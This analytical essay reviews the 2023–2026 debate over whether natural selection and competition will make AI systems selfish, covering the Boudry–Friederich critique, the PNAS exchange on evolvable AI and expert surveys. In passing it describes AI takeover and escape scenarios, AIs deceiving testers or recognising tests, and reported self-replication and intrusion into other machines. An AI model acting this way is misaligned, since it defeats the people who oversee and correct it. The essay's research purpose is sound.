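Their paper opens with a remark by a machine-learning researcher, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. In interviews recorded between 2016 and 2019, he said that if people program advanced AIs incorrectly, natural selection "will favor those systems that prioritize their own survival above all else". He said this years before Hendrycks's paper, so it isn't a response to it, but it does show that at least one leading researcher in the field had already found the evolutionary argument plausible.

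Boudry and Friederich discuss only that argument and not instrumental convergence, which was Hinton's reason for expecting AIs to try to preserve themselves. A reader could accept their whole paper and still believe most of what the overview says about rogue AIs.

### How Darwinian AI development is

Under Lewontin's conditions, natural selection is either at work or not. In 2009, the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed a more graded approach, which places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how faithfully individuals pass on their traits, whether small changes in a trait make small differences to fitness, and how much success depends on an individual's own qualities rather than luck. Most animals and plants are "paradigmatic" cases. The many "marginal" cases include most computer viruses, which multiply but don't mutate, and empires, which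 grow at different rates without clearly reproducing. Hendrycks borrows Godfrey-Smith's stricter conditions but not this scale.

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with ordinary biological evolution on several of these dimensions and add some of their own.

| Feature | Typical biological evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation, and the mixing of genes through sex | Copying errors or designers' deliberate changes; Hendrycks does not say which will dominate |
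| Inheritance | From a small number of parents | Also from competitors' products and open-source models |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Foresight | None | Engineers partly understand what a change will do, and people choose which systems to release |

Evolution needs copying that is very good but not perfect. Cells make about one error for every 100,000 letters of DNA they copy, and proofreading and repair then cut that rate at least a hundredfold. Computers normally copy a model exactly, so variation among AIs must come almost entirely from new training and redesign, which people direct.

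Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important difference. Aircraft designers use trial and error, but they also know some aerodynamics, so they can predict which changes are worth trying. People then also choose among the results, and this choice has a larger effect than the predictions, since a breeder can start from random mutations and still get the animal she wanted.

A less Darwinian process can be just as dangerous. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" when developers borrow freely across lineages. But the biologist Rob Brooks points out in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* that bacteria also borrow genes from distant relatives, and that this makes them resistant to antibiotics faster. Brooks reports that an AI might similarly look for code that would help it replicate and add that code to itself. Borrowing and large redesigns make AI a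 poor match for Darwin's theory, but they also let useful traits spread quickly, whether or not the traits are good for people. The reassuring part of Boudry and Friederich's paper is therefore its claim about who does the selecting.

### Domestication

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are so far fully domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos made a similar point in 2015, writing that a system that failed to do what people want would soon die out.

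The paper's main accusation is that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI development meets the minimal definition, then predicts the selfish behavior that comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Dog breeding also meets the minimal definition, since dogs satisfy all of Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have made many breeds meek and obedient. An aggressive dog often leaves no offspring because its owners kill it or stop it from breeding.

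The accusation is mostly fair, and it also applies to Hendrycks's idea of selfish information. Saying that a cocker spaniel's genes cleverly use floppy ears to manipulate people adds nothing to the plain explanation that people like floppy ears. Hendrycks can still rely on his point about careless rivals, because it concerns what breeders under pressure will choose and so applies even if everyone agrees that AI development is a kind of breeding.

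Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AIs could still be dangerous. An army could breed AIs for killing, just as people have bred fighting dogs that sometimes attack their owners. Boudry and Friederich conclude only that the outcome depends on what the breeders want.

Boudry and Friederich respond to Hendrycks's point about traits that a system hides from its trainers by arguing that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so the argument threatens to become circular. This works against the idea of an AI that deliberately schemes, but deceptive traits can also build up without scheming, as they do in Harris's model. Their better objection is that such a buildup would have to continue for many generations without the designers noticing and correcting it. They know of no compelling reason to expect that, and Harris's model doesn't provide one because it leaves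 out any response by people.

### Competition and safety in other industries

Boudry and Friederich examine the idea that companies in a hurry might produce dangerous AIs even though none of them wants to. They test it by looking at two industries in which safety improved as competition increased.

Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Engineers learned more, governments regulated, investigators studied every accident, and passengers avoided airlines they didn't trust. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Safety standards in nuclear power also rose over the decades, although early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would wear them down. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, even counting accidents. Hendrycks himself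 accepts that competition can make a technology safer.

These cases refute the claim that competition always erodes safety, but they are less useful for predicting what will happen with AI. Airline passengers have a strong reason to care about crashes because they could die in them, whereas a company that buys an AI agent may profit from it while other people suffer the damage. Airlines and reactor builders also learned from disasters that their industries and regulators survived. The overview takes Chernobyl as a warning, while Boudry and Friederich point to the nuclear industry's whole record. Both uses are legitimate, but a good average offers little reassurance if a single failure could be irreversible.

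Boudry and Friederich discuss two differences themselves. The first is that nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few known failures, such as loss of coolant, while AI could cause harm in many ways that nobody has listed. They grant that this makes regulation harder but see no reason why it would favor selfishness. The second is that AI systems are opaque, even to the engineers who build them. They reply that animals and crops were also opaque before modern genetics, yet people bred them successfully. They add that breeders sometimes got it wrong, and that new varieties of potato were often poisonous. Farmers could stop planting a bad potato, but it might be harder to withdraw an AI system that a whole economy had come to depend on, which is one of Hendrycks's main worries.

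### What they grant Hendrycks

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs could come to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they "went feral" for many generations, meaning that they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money. They illustrate this with a scenario from Domingos, in which an army walls off a huge jungle and lets millions of robots fight for control of the factory that makes new ones.

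Boudry and Friederich do not think that every loss of human control would lead to blind selection among AIs. Very intelligent AIs might instead plan their own evolution, and people would have no assurance that those plans served human interests. They say such scenarios deserve to be taken seriously, even though they aren't Darwinian.

According to the biology review *Getting Back to Nature*, domestication can make organisms less able to thrive in the wild, but many have gone feral anyway. By analogy, breeding AIs to depend on people would probably reduce the danger of their going feral but not remove it.

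### The special issue and its editors

The critique appeared in a special issue on AI safety that had close ties to CAIS. CAIS announced the call for papers on a page about its 2023 fellowship for philosophers, naming Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks as editors. It also lists the special issue among the fellowship's results. Kirk-Giannini, who teaches philosophy at Rutgers University, held a CAIS fellowship in 2023. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside thank him for feedback in the overview, and Boudry and Friederich thank him for discussion in their paper. KB, the Dutch national library, lists 22 papers in the issue. At least seven are by philosophers whose other work CAIS reports in its fellowship news, though the issue also includes openly skeptical titles such as David Thorstad's "Against the singularity hypothesis".

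These ties don't seem to have protected Hendrycks from criticism. When Kirk-Giannini shared the critique online, he wrote that he thought it showed "serious problems" with the evolutionary case for expecting AI alignment to fail. Boudry and Friederich deposited an anonymized version of *The Selfish Machine* in 2023 and later thanked an anonymous referee, which suggests that the reviewer did not know who they were. The acknowledgments in the overview show that Kirk-Giannini commented on it, but he may not have agreed with it.

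A journal published a long critique of a popular preprint partly because people connected with CAIS had organized an issue on the subject. The critique is therefore weaker evidence of general interest among philosophers than it would have been in an ordinary issue, and it is no evidence about machine-learning researchers.

### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

The debate moved to biology in April 2026, when *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI*, by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. *Evolvable AI* warns about AI systems that can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. Boudry and Friederich distinguish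 domesticated from feral AIs in nearly the same way.

Müller and colleagues base their fears about ecosystems on decades of experiments with digital organisms. In Tierra, for example, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and parasites and cheats evolve among them without being designed. They suggest that evolvable AI could bring about a "major transition", a term from Szathmáry's work with John Maynard Smith for changes as basic as the origin of multicellular life. This would not require intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more complex than itself.

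Müller and colleagues also doubt that breeding is as safe as the comparison with dogs implies. People have bred animals for fur, milk or meat, and none of these traits helps an animal escape. Developers breed AIs for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive them or get away. Imperfect control also favors whatever evades it, just as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Müller and colleagues therefore want people to control AI replication, to treat model variants as genetic material, and to change the selection pressures so that they don't favor deception.

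Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* describes Steels as the founder of the AI laboratory at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where he is now an emeritus professor. His co-authorship makes the paper one of the few recorded cases of an academic AI researcher endorsing part of Hendrycks's argument. The endorsement is qualified, because Müller, Steels and Szathmáry do not claim, as Hendrycks does, that market competition already amounts to dangerous natural selection. A press statement from Steels's academy, KVAB's *AI wetenschappers en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI* (2026), comes closer to that claim. It describes agents that copy themselves and compete on how useful they are to users, and concludes that Darwinian evolution will inevitably begin.

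Boudry answered in a letter to PNAS, condensed from his longer essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks Müller and colleagues exaggerate how close it is. They had cited the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites coding agents and tests the new versions, as a step toward an ecosystem. Boudry correctly points out that it is still a breeder scenario by the definitions both sides use, because people chose the tests, which are standard programming benchmarks.

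Boudry's other answers vary in strength. Müller and colleagues argued that when anyone can download and modify a model, the result looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers with different preferences bred medieval crops without any central plan, and that such variety makes it less likely that one selfish type will take over. This is a good reply to the fear of a single dominant type, but it does less to answer the worry that some users will breed AIs for fraud or addiction, which Boudry accepts could happen. He compares this to the design of cigarettes and blames human intentions, not blind evolution. The distinction makes no difference to the victims, but it suggests that laws against the people responsible would be more useful than methods for containing a new life form.

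Boudry also observes that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so this is weak evidence about whether agents that write code and use the internet will stay controllable.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry begin *Reply to Boudry* (2026) with the precautionary principle. They quote the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further than the declaration and say that the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Under that rule, one sufficiently pessimistic expert could determine policy, whatever it cost. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power kept people burning coal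 and gas, and the air pollution killed tens of thousands. He allows an exception for risks that are truly catastrophic and irreversible, so he and his opponents mainly disagree about whether AI evolution is one of them.

To show that experts are worried, Müller and colleagues cite Hendrycks, whom they call "a top expert on AI safety with a hands-on background in AI development". They say that his "intuition" and their own converge on a need for immediate regulation. This is striking praise for an unreviewed preprint, and far warmer than Cowen's response to it. The agreement is weak evidence, because Müller and colleagues had read Hendrycks and used his argument in their own paper, so the two judgments are not independent. Boudry had objected to the same argument.

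Müller and colleagues are more persuasive on testing. They argue that evaluation of complex AIs will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that testers judge a system by its outward behavior because they can't understand how it works inside. Such tests can easily miss a rare catastrophic failure. Boudry concedes that this is probably true and "not without risk", but answers that breeders worked the same way for thousands of years. His answer doesn't address rare failures, which matter much more in a system with millions of users than in a litter of dogs.

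The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive, because they continue the kinds of stories people tell and gain nothing by it. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training. They are right about the immediate danger, since a person who has been fooled is worse off either way, but Boudry is right that this doesn't make the process Darwinian.

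By the end of the exchange, the two sides were closer than the titles of their articles suggest. Boudry expects that some AIs will eventually go feral, through accident or malice, and that getting rid of them all would be very hard. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. But he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions and have broken into other machines to do so, but they concede that this is not yet a result of evolution.

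### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry says a Darwinian case would require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations, pass on their deceptiveness, and benefit from it in the environment where selection takes place. A population of agents that reproduced without anyone's permission and became better at evading deletion from one generation to the next would meet this standard, and would prove Boudry wrong about how far off the danger is. An agent that escaped and copied itself once would not meet it. If many years passed without such a population, while agents capable of copying themselves became common, Müller and colleagues would look too alarmed about the timing, but this would not affect the claim that feral AIs would be dangerous.

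Hendrycks's claim about ordinary commercial competition needs different evidence. Boudry cites an argument that companies compete to build better-behaved models and that scores on alignment tests have risen, and he calls this domestication "working as advertised". But a model that had learned to recognize tests would also score well. Comparing how successive models from competing companies behave in ordinary use would be more informative. If bad behavior became rarer in ordinary use as well as in tests, that would support Boudry and Friederich, whereas a growing gap between test results and ordinary behavior would support Hendrycks.

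Hardly anyone could make such comparisons without better records, which two researchers in India proposed in July 2026. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, welcome the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but think regulators can't apply it until somebody makes it measurable. They would check a system for five properties:

- It can create new copies or instances of itself.
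- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- Something produces variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging models.
- Rewards, benchmarks, user engagement or the market favor some variants over others.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through a browser, cloud computing or a robot.

Three of these are essentially Lewontin's conditions, and the other two concern whether the system could evolve beyond human control. Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memory, model merges and other components, so that investigators could trace which traits spread and from where. Their proposed thresholds include bans on AIs that acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. These rules are clear, but Rana and Singh don't say how much inheritance or variation would be too much. Lineage records could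 help researchers work that out by showing whether harmful traits were becoming more common. The records could not rule out a failure too rare to have happened yet, so the two sides would still have to argue about precaution on that point.

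## The charge that the papers are speculative and cannot be tested

Boudry and his opponents could describe evidence that would change their minds. Most of the machine-learning researchers who dismissed extinction fears in 2023 made the more basic complaint that nobody had offered much evidence for those fears. They directed it at the extinction statement or at the idea of an AI takeover in general. No machine-learning academic appears to have published a detailed critique of the overview on these grounds, and the best-known dismissal came before the overview was public.

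### What researchers said in 2023

LeCun made that remark at a press event in Paris on 13 June. He called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023). He accepted that machines would eventually outsmart people but said this was many years away. He said that asking now how to make them safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside posted the overview eight days later, so he can't have been responding to it. The natural-selection paper had been public since March, but he doesn't refer to it in his reported remarks.

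The complaint predates the Center's 2023 papers. In a 2015 interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), the computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing safety mechanisms for human-level AI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. He called the context for such work "absurdly speculative".

Kyunghyun Cho of New York University, known for foundational work on machine translation, responded to CAIS more directly. In VentureBeat's *Top AI researcher dismisses AI extinction fears, challenges 'hero scientist' narrative*, when asked about the extinction statement, Cho said that there were too many such letters and that talk of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room", leaving no time for the harm and good that AI was already doing. Cho respected Hinton and Bengio but thought their warnings carried too much weight. Cho said that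 people choose their own probabilities for future events and decide for themselves how bad each would be, and that these choices are always partly subjective.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, three of them academics in Montreal and one a vice president at Google Research, replied to the CAIS statement at greater length in the magazine *Noema*. They called extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario" that depends on dubious assumptions. They quote the statement but neither of the papers. They still reject the natural-selection paper's main premise, writing that describing evolution as selfishness and competition between species misrepresents biology. They argue that natural selection very often produces cooperation between species, and that an AI that depends on people for electricity and chips would have reason to keep them alive.

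Nearly all of this criticism appeared in interviews and magazines. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis of the skeptics' case, likewise draws on popular media, such as critics' blog posts, opinion pieces and social media posts. CAIS had written its papers for the public, and researchers responded in popular media too, usually without naming the text they were responding to.

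### The Munk Debate

On 22 June, the day after the overview came out, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against the motion that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who also studies AI, argued for it. The debate took place in a sold-out hall in Toronto, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. The audience vote moved a few points toward the skeptics, but the voting system malfunctioned, so the result is unreliable.

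The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, published interviews that its executive director, Rudyard Griffiths, had recorded with the speakers beforehand. Neither LeCun nor Mitchell mentions the CAIS papers in the interviews, though Tegmark brings up the extinction statement.

Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, looked into a newspaper's report that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to the worker. She found that the evidence was weaker than the report suggested. A person had proposed using the worker and had typed everything in, since GPT-4 could not access the web. Mitchell was criticizing how people reported such results, but her warning is also a fair one for any survey of risks that relies on striking examples.

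Griffiths then described a scenario very close to the one in the natural-selection paper, in which competition leads companies and governments to leave every decision to AI. Mitchell said she saw no evidence for it, because humans are such a big part of what AI is and will remain so for the near future. She disagrees with Hendrycks about timing but doesn't address the competitive pressure to delegate, which is the part of his argument that most needs an answer. Mitchell thought misuse by bad actors was the only plausible danger, and doubted that even this could end humanity, because institutions and technologies give society many layers of protection.

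When Griffiths asked LeCun what he would have to see to become as concerned as Hinton, LeCun didn't name any observation. He said that Hinton had recently come to expect human-level AI sooner, and that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Someone who demands testable claims from the other side should be able to answer Griffiths's question. Later in the interview, LeCun did make one testable forecast. He called systems such as ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that more controllable designs would replace them within five years, by June 2028. His stated reason for not being worried was his own idea for a controllable design, which nobody had built yet.

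### Invented stories and real cases

Jammot reported in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023) that Gary Marcus, a psychologist, AI critic and emeritus professor at New York University, was not very worried about extinction "because the scenarios are not that concrete". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* appeared 17 days later with several concrete scenarios. These may have addressed his objection, but adding detail to a scenario doesn't make it better supported and usually makes it less likely.

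As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that a story has six steps, each with a 70% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. The whole story then has a chance of 0.7⁶, or about 12%, even though every step looks probable. But there are many possible stories, and if ten unrelated ones each had a 2% chance, the chance that at least one came true would be about 18%. A reader therefore learns little about the total risk from finding one of CAIS's stories far-fetched or gripping.

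Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside write in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that their stories are hypothetical and meant to help readers picture the processes involved, and that some of the catastrophes they outline are incompatible with others. This is a good answer to anyone who reads the stories as forecasts, but it works less well for the natural-selection paper. Hendrycks labels the main story there "fictional, speculative, hypothetical", but he introduces it and its cheerful companion as "one optimistic, the other realistic", which undercuts much of the disclaimer. He also calls the optimistic story highly improbable.

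The overview cites real events as well as stories. Its chapter on malicious use opens with the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 13 people in the hope of bringing about the end of the world. It also describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design AI to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours, the system had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, some of them already known and deadly. Together, the cases show that some people want mass death and that AI can propose ways to cause it. They don't show that AI would enable an amateur to succeed, because the cult had no such system and the experiment produced only designs on a computer.

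Skeptics have also used loose comparisons in place of evidence. In a letter titled *Existential Risk?*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng endorsed the argument that each new technology sets off a predictable moral panic. He pointed to a website of old fears, such as the fear that elevators caused brain fever. Such a collection can't show how often alarms turn out to be false unless it also includes the ones that were justified. Ng did notice that the current fears were different because prominent scientists shared them.

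### The missing probabilities

The overview does not estimate the likelihood of any catastrophe it describes. It defends this by appealing to risk management, in which people ask what could go wrong before it does. In the natural-selection paper, Hendrycks similarly argues that governments should have planned for a pandemic before COVID-19, and should plan for several AI disasters even though some will never happen.

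Asking what could go wrong, and not only what probably will, is a sensible way to list hazards, because an engineer who considered only probable failures would miss some of the worst ones. But such a list isn't enough to decide how much to spend on each hazard, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* calls for laws, treaties and a large share of companies' research staff. It also claims that the probability of existential catastrophe is too high for rapid AI development to be prudent. It gives no figure for that probability, though it does set a target of bringing the risk below a negligible level such as 0.001% per century.

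Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, explain why such figures are hard to come by in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They were writing about forecasts in general, and they consider three ways of justifying a probability:

- Past cases: an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has ever happened.
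- A reliable theory: astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate the risk from a very large one. Nobody has a comparable model of AI progress and of how people will govern it.
- The forecaster's judgment: this is all that remains, and it deserves trust only if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions.

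When Cowen asked for a model, he was in effect asking for the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good forecasting record could make up for its absence. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. Telling the two apart from their results would take between a hundred million and a trillion forecasts, depending on the scoring rule. The overview's target of 0.001% is a thousand times smaller than 1%, so no forecaster's record could show whether the world had met it.

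"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" comes closest to a calculation when it discusses engineered pandemics. It cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and technology to create new pathogens. It says the chance of a pandemic that kills millions is proportional to the number of such people, and that AI assistants could increase this number by orders of magnitude. On that reasoning, a hundredfold increase, to three million people, would raise the risk a hundredfold. But nobody knows the risk from the first 30,000, so the probability of such a pandemic can't be calculated this way. The reasoning also assumes that the newcomers would be as likely as the experts to attempt an attack and to succeed, although people without years of laboratory experience might well be more willing to try and less able to do it.

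Richards and colleagues compare the case for making extinction a global priority with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Analysts often measure the importance of a risk by multiplying its harm by its probability. If extinction is infinitely harmful, it outranks every other problem however unlikely it is, because infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside don't go that far, since they would accept a small enough risk. But they come close when they tell people who want to develop AI quickly that humanity might lose some galaxies through delay but could lose the cosmos through extinction.

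The lack of probabilities matters most when people must choose which risks to address. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside reply that society can deal with present and future harms together, just as it studies several diseases at once, and that the two are often connected. Mass surveillance, for example, could lead to permanent totalitarianism. Richards and colleagues answer that legislators can pass only a limited number of laws a year, and that some rules would conflict. Limits on releasing models openly might keep a dangerous system contained but also protect monopolies. A legislator considering such limits would have to weigh these risks without any probabilities from the overview.

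### Which claims could turn out to be false

A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation could count against it. An engineer can test the claim "This bridge will hold a 40-ton truck" by driving such a truck onto the bridge, but no number of safe crossings would disprove "This bridge could collapse someday." The second claim may still be worth taking seriously. An engineer who finds cracks in the supports has a good reason to make it, and other people can check that reason by inspecting the cracks.

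Another ten years without a catastrophe would not refute the claim that AI could cause one, and might not even count against it. The claim that AI help lets novices make pathogens is easier to test. Researchers could recruit people with no laboratory training, randomly assign half to work with an AI model and half with only the internet, and have everyone attempt the necessary techniques on harmless organisms. If the people with AI did no better, the claim would be false for that model and those tasks.

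Some of the claims about biology in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* can already be tested. The overview says that systems like ChatGPT can provide step-by-step instructions for creating deadly pathogens, and experts could check this by reading the instructions. But it adds that future versions could be even more helpful, and if that prediction fails for one model, a believer can always apply it to the next. To be properly testable, the prediction needs a named model, a task and a date.

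Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who study technology and society, criticized the wider literature more harshly. They read 81 peer-reviewed articles on AI and existential risk and concluded that the futures in them can "neither be proven or disproven", only judged more or less plausible. They found the literature unclear about what warning signs to look for, and found almost nothing in it about the chips, investment and politics that any future AI depends on. They mention the CAIS statement, but their sample could not include either CAIS paper because they accepted only articles from two databases of reviewed research. Their criticism about warning signs would fit the overview better than their criticism about missing social conditions, which would fit poorly because two of the overview's four categories concern competition and the organizations that build AI.

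Hendrycks's reply, which applies only to the natural-selection paper, is that the risk has left "the realm of speculation" because AI meets the Lewontin conditions. Those conditions are observable, but they don't determine which traits selection favors, so the part of the argument about harm is as speculative as before.

His comparison with eclipse prediction has a similar weakness. People had recorded many earlier eclipses and could check whether the next one came when predicted, but in 2023 nobody had such a record of the traits that spread among autonomous AI agents. Researchers can build one, and the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues was a small start. The claim that agents with looser constraints outcompete law-abiding ones could fail in such an experiment, so it is a much better scientific claim than the paper's conclusion that humanity may lose control of its future.

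### Whether the evidence would come in time

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, "it may be too late". A scientist would see this as a defect in the claim, because nobody could learn from its confirmation, but Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside see it as a reason to act early. They write that waiting to understand COVID-19 fully before acting would have been a mistake, and that there could be very little time to stop an AI disaster once someone notices it.

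They also cite a report for the US Department of Defense, which says that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. The report is about buying aircraft, so it bears on LeCun's turbojet example. Aircraft designers can make those early decisions because they already know roughly what an aircraft is. The figure therefore supports early safety work on the chatbots and agents that companies were already building in 2023, but it gives less support to work on a superhuman system of unknown design, the kind LeCun had in mind.

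LeCun expected the evidence to arrive in time. He told The Hub that engineers would first build systems considerably less intelligent than humans, run them in isolation where they could turn them off, and make them smarter step by step. Responding to a similar point, Bengio said that nobody knows whether the missing ingredients are a few years or decades away. He asked whether people could take that chance, given how little they had done about climate change over decades.

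A central point in this disagreement seems to be whether people could recover from early failures. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast into their premises. They compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superhuman AI. The two agreed about what current systems can do and that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Across the podcast, optimists and pessimists about existential risk also differed mainly over forecasts and what causes what. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of researchers, but the result suggests that evidence could in principle narrow the dispute.

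Richards and colleagues have the most useful proposal for what to watch. An AI that could do without people would need fully automated mines, shipping, power plants, chip factories and data centers. They call each major step toward such an economy a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. A government giving AI control of weapons of mass destruction would be another checkpoint. Hendrycks could accept these as warning signs, since he also expects AIs to cooperate with people for as long as the AIs need them.

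A checkpoint protects people only if companies and governments stop when they reach it, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* predicts that rivals will continue. Richards and colleagues also acknowledge that an AI might manipulate people into doing its physical work, and they recommend research on the manipulation that already happens. The prediction about rivals could be tested. If companies and governments regularly slowed down when they reached a danger they had named in advance, that would be evidence against the overview's account of the AI race. The checkpoints would offer little reassurance if they regularly noticed the danger and continued.

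### Whether the critics were typical

Cho agreed with another researcher that effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that has put much of its effort into AI risk, were loud but "still a fringe group" within machine learning. That may be true, but surveys show that concern about extreme outcomes extends well beyond the movement. The surveys covered views on the risk, not on the CAIS papers.

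In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. They reported the results in January 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Many researchers evidently held both views. Their position is far from both LeCun's dismissal and the 80% chance of doom that Cowen attributed to Hendrycks.

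The table compares their median answers with those from a forecasting tournament in late 2022, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the most thorough exercise of its kind. The tournament's participants spent months trying to persuade one another.

| Who answered | What they were estimating | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | AI causes human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
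| AI researchers, 2023 survey | The same outcome, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Experienced forecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The first two rows can't both be right, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome and so can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two versions of the question, and mentioning a specific mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. The respondents' forecasts were also unstable. Their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey only a year before. These answers are good evidence of what researchers worry about, but not of the actual risk.

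About 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part in their survey. Narayanan and Kapoor note that critics have faulted the survey for this, since worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. At the extreme, if everyone who didn't respond put the risk below 10%, the share who put it at 10% or more would fall to between 6% and 8%. The true share is probably between that and the survey's result. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a further bias, because people who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers.

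Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is a much smaller survey, of 111 AI experts, but it covered what they knew as well as what they believed. Among them, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, Hinton's reason for expecting AIs to preserve themselves, and the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field concludes that people communicating AI safety should start by explaining the basic concepts. But lack of concern may also explain the unfamiliarity, since researchers who think a subject is silly don't usually read about it. Either way, many of the unconcerned experts had never come across the arguments in the overview's chapter on rogue AIs, so they had not rejected them.

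## How the papers' claims compare with later events

By December 2026, researchers could compare the papers' claims with more than three years of events. Five of the claims are specific enough to check, at least partly. They concern biological weapons, competition between companies, accidents, proxy gaming, and selection for systems that merely seem useful.

Each claim has a modest version, in which people can survive and correct the harm, and a larger one, in which the same process ends in catastrophe. Evidence for the modest version supports the larger one only if that evidence is more likely when the larger one is true than when it is false. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an eventual AI catastrophe at 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Suppose she also thinks, to use invented figures, that serious accidents at AI companies by 2026 were 90% likely if the world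 is heading for catastrophe and 60% likely if it isn't. Once the accidents have happened, she should raise her estimate from 5% to about 7%. If she had thought accidents equally likely either way, she should leave it at 5%.

### Biological weapons

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside write in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that AI assistants could give "orders of magnitude more people" the skills to make an engineered pathogen. A randomized trial in which AI gave novices little or no help would count against the claim.

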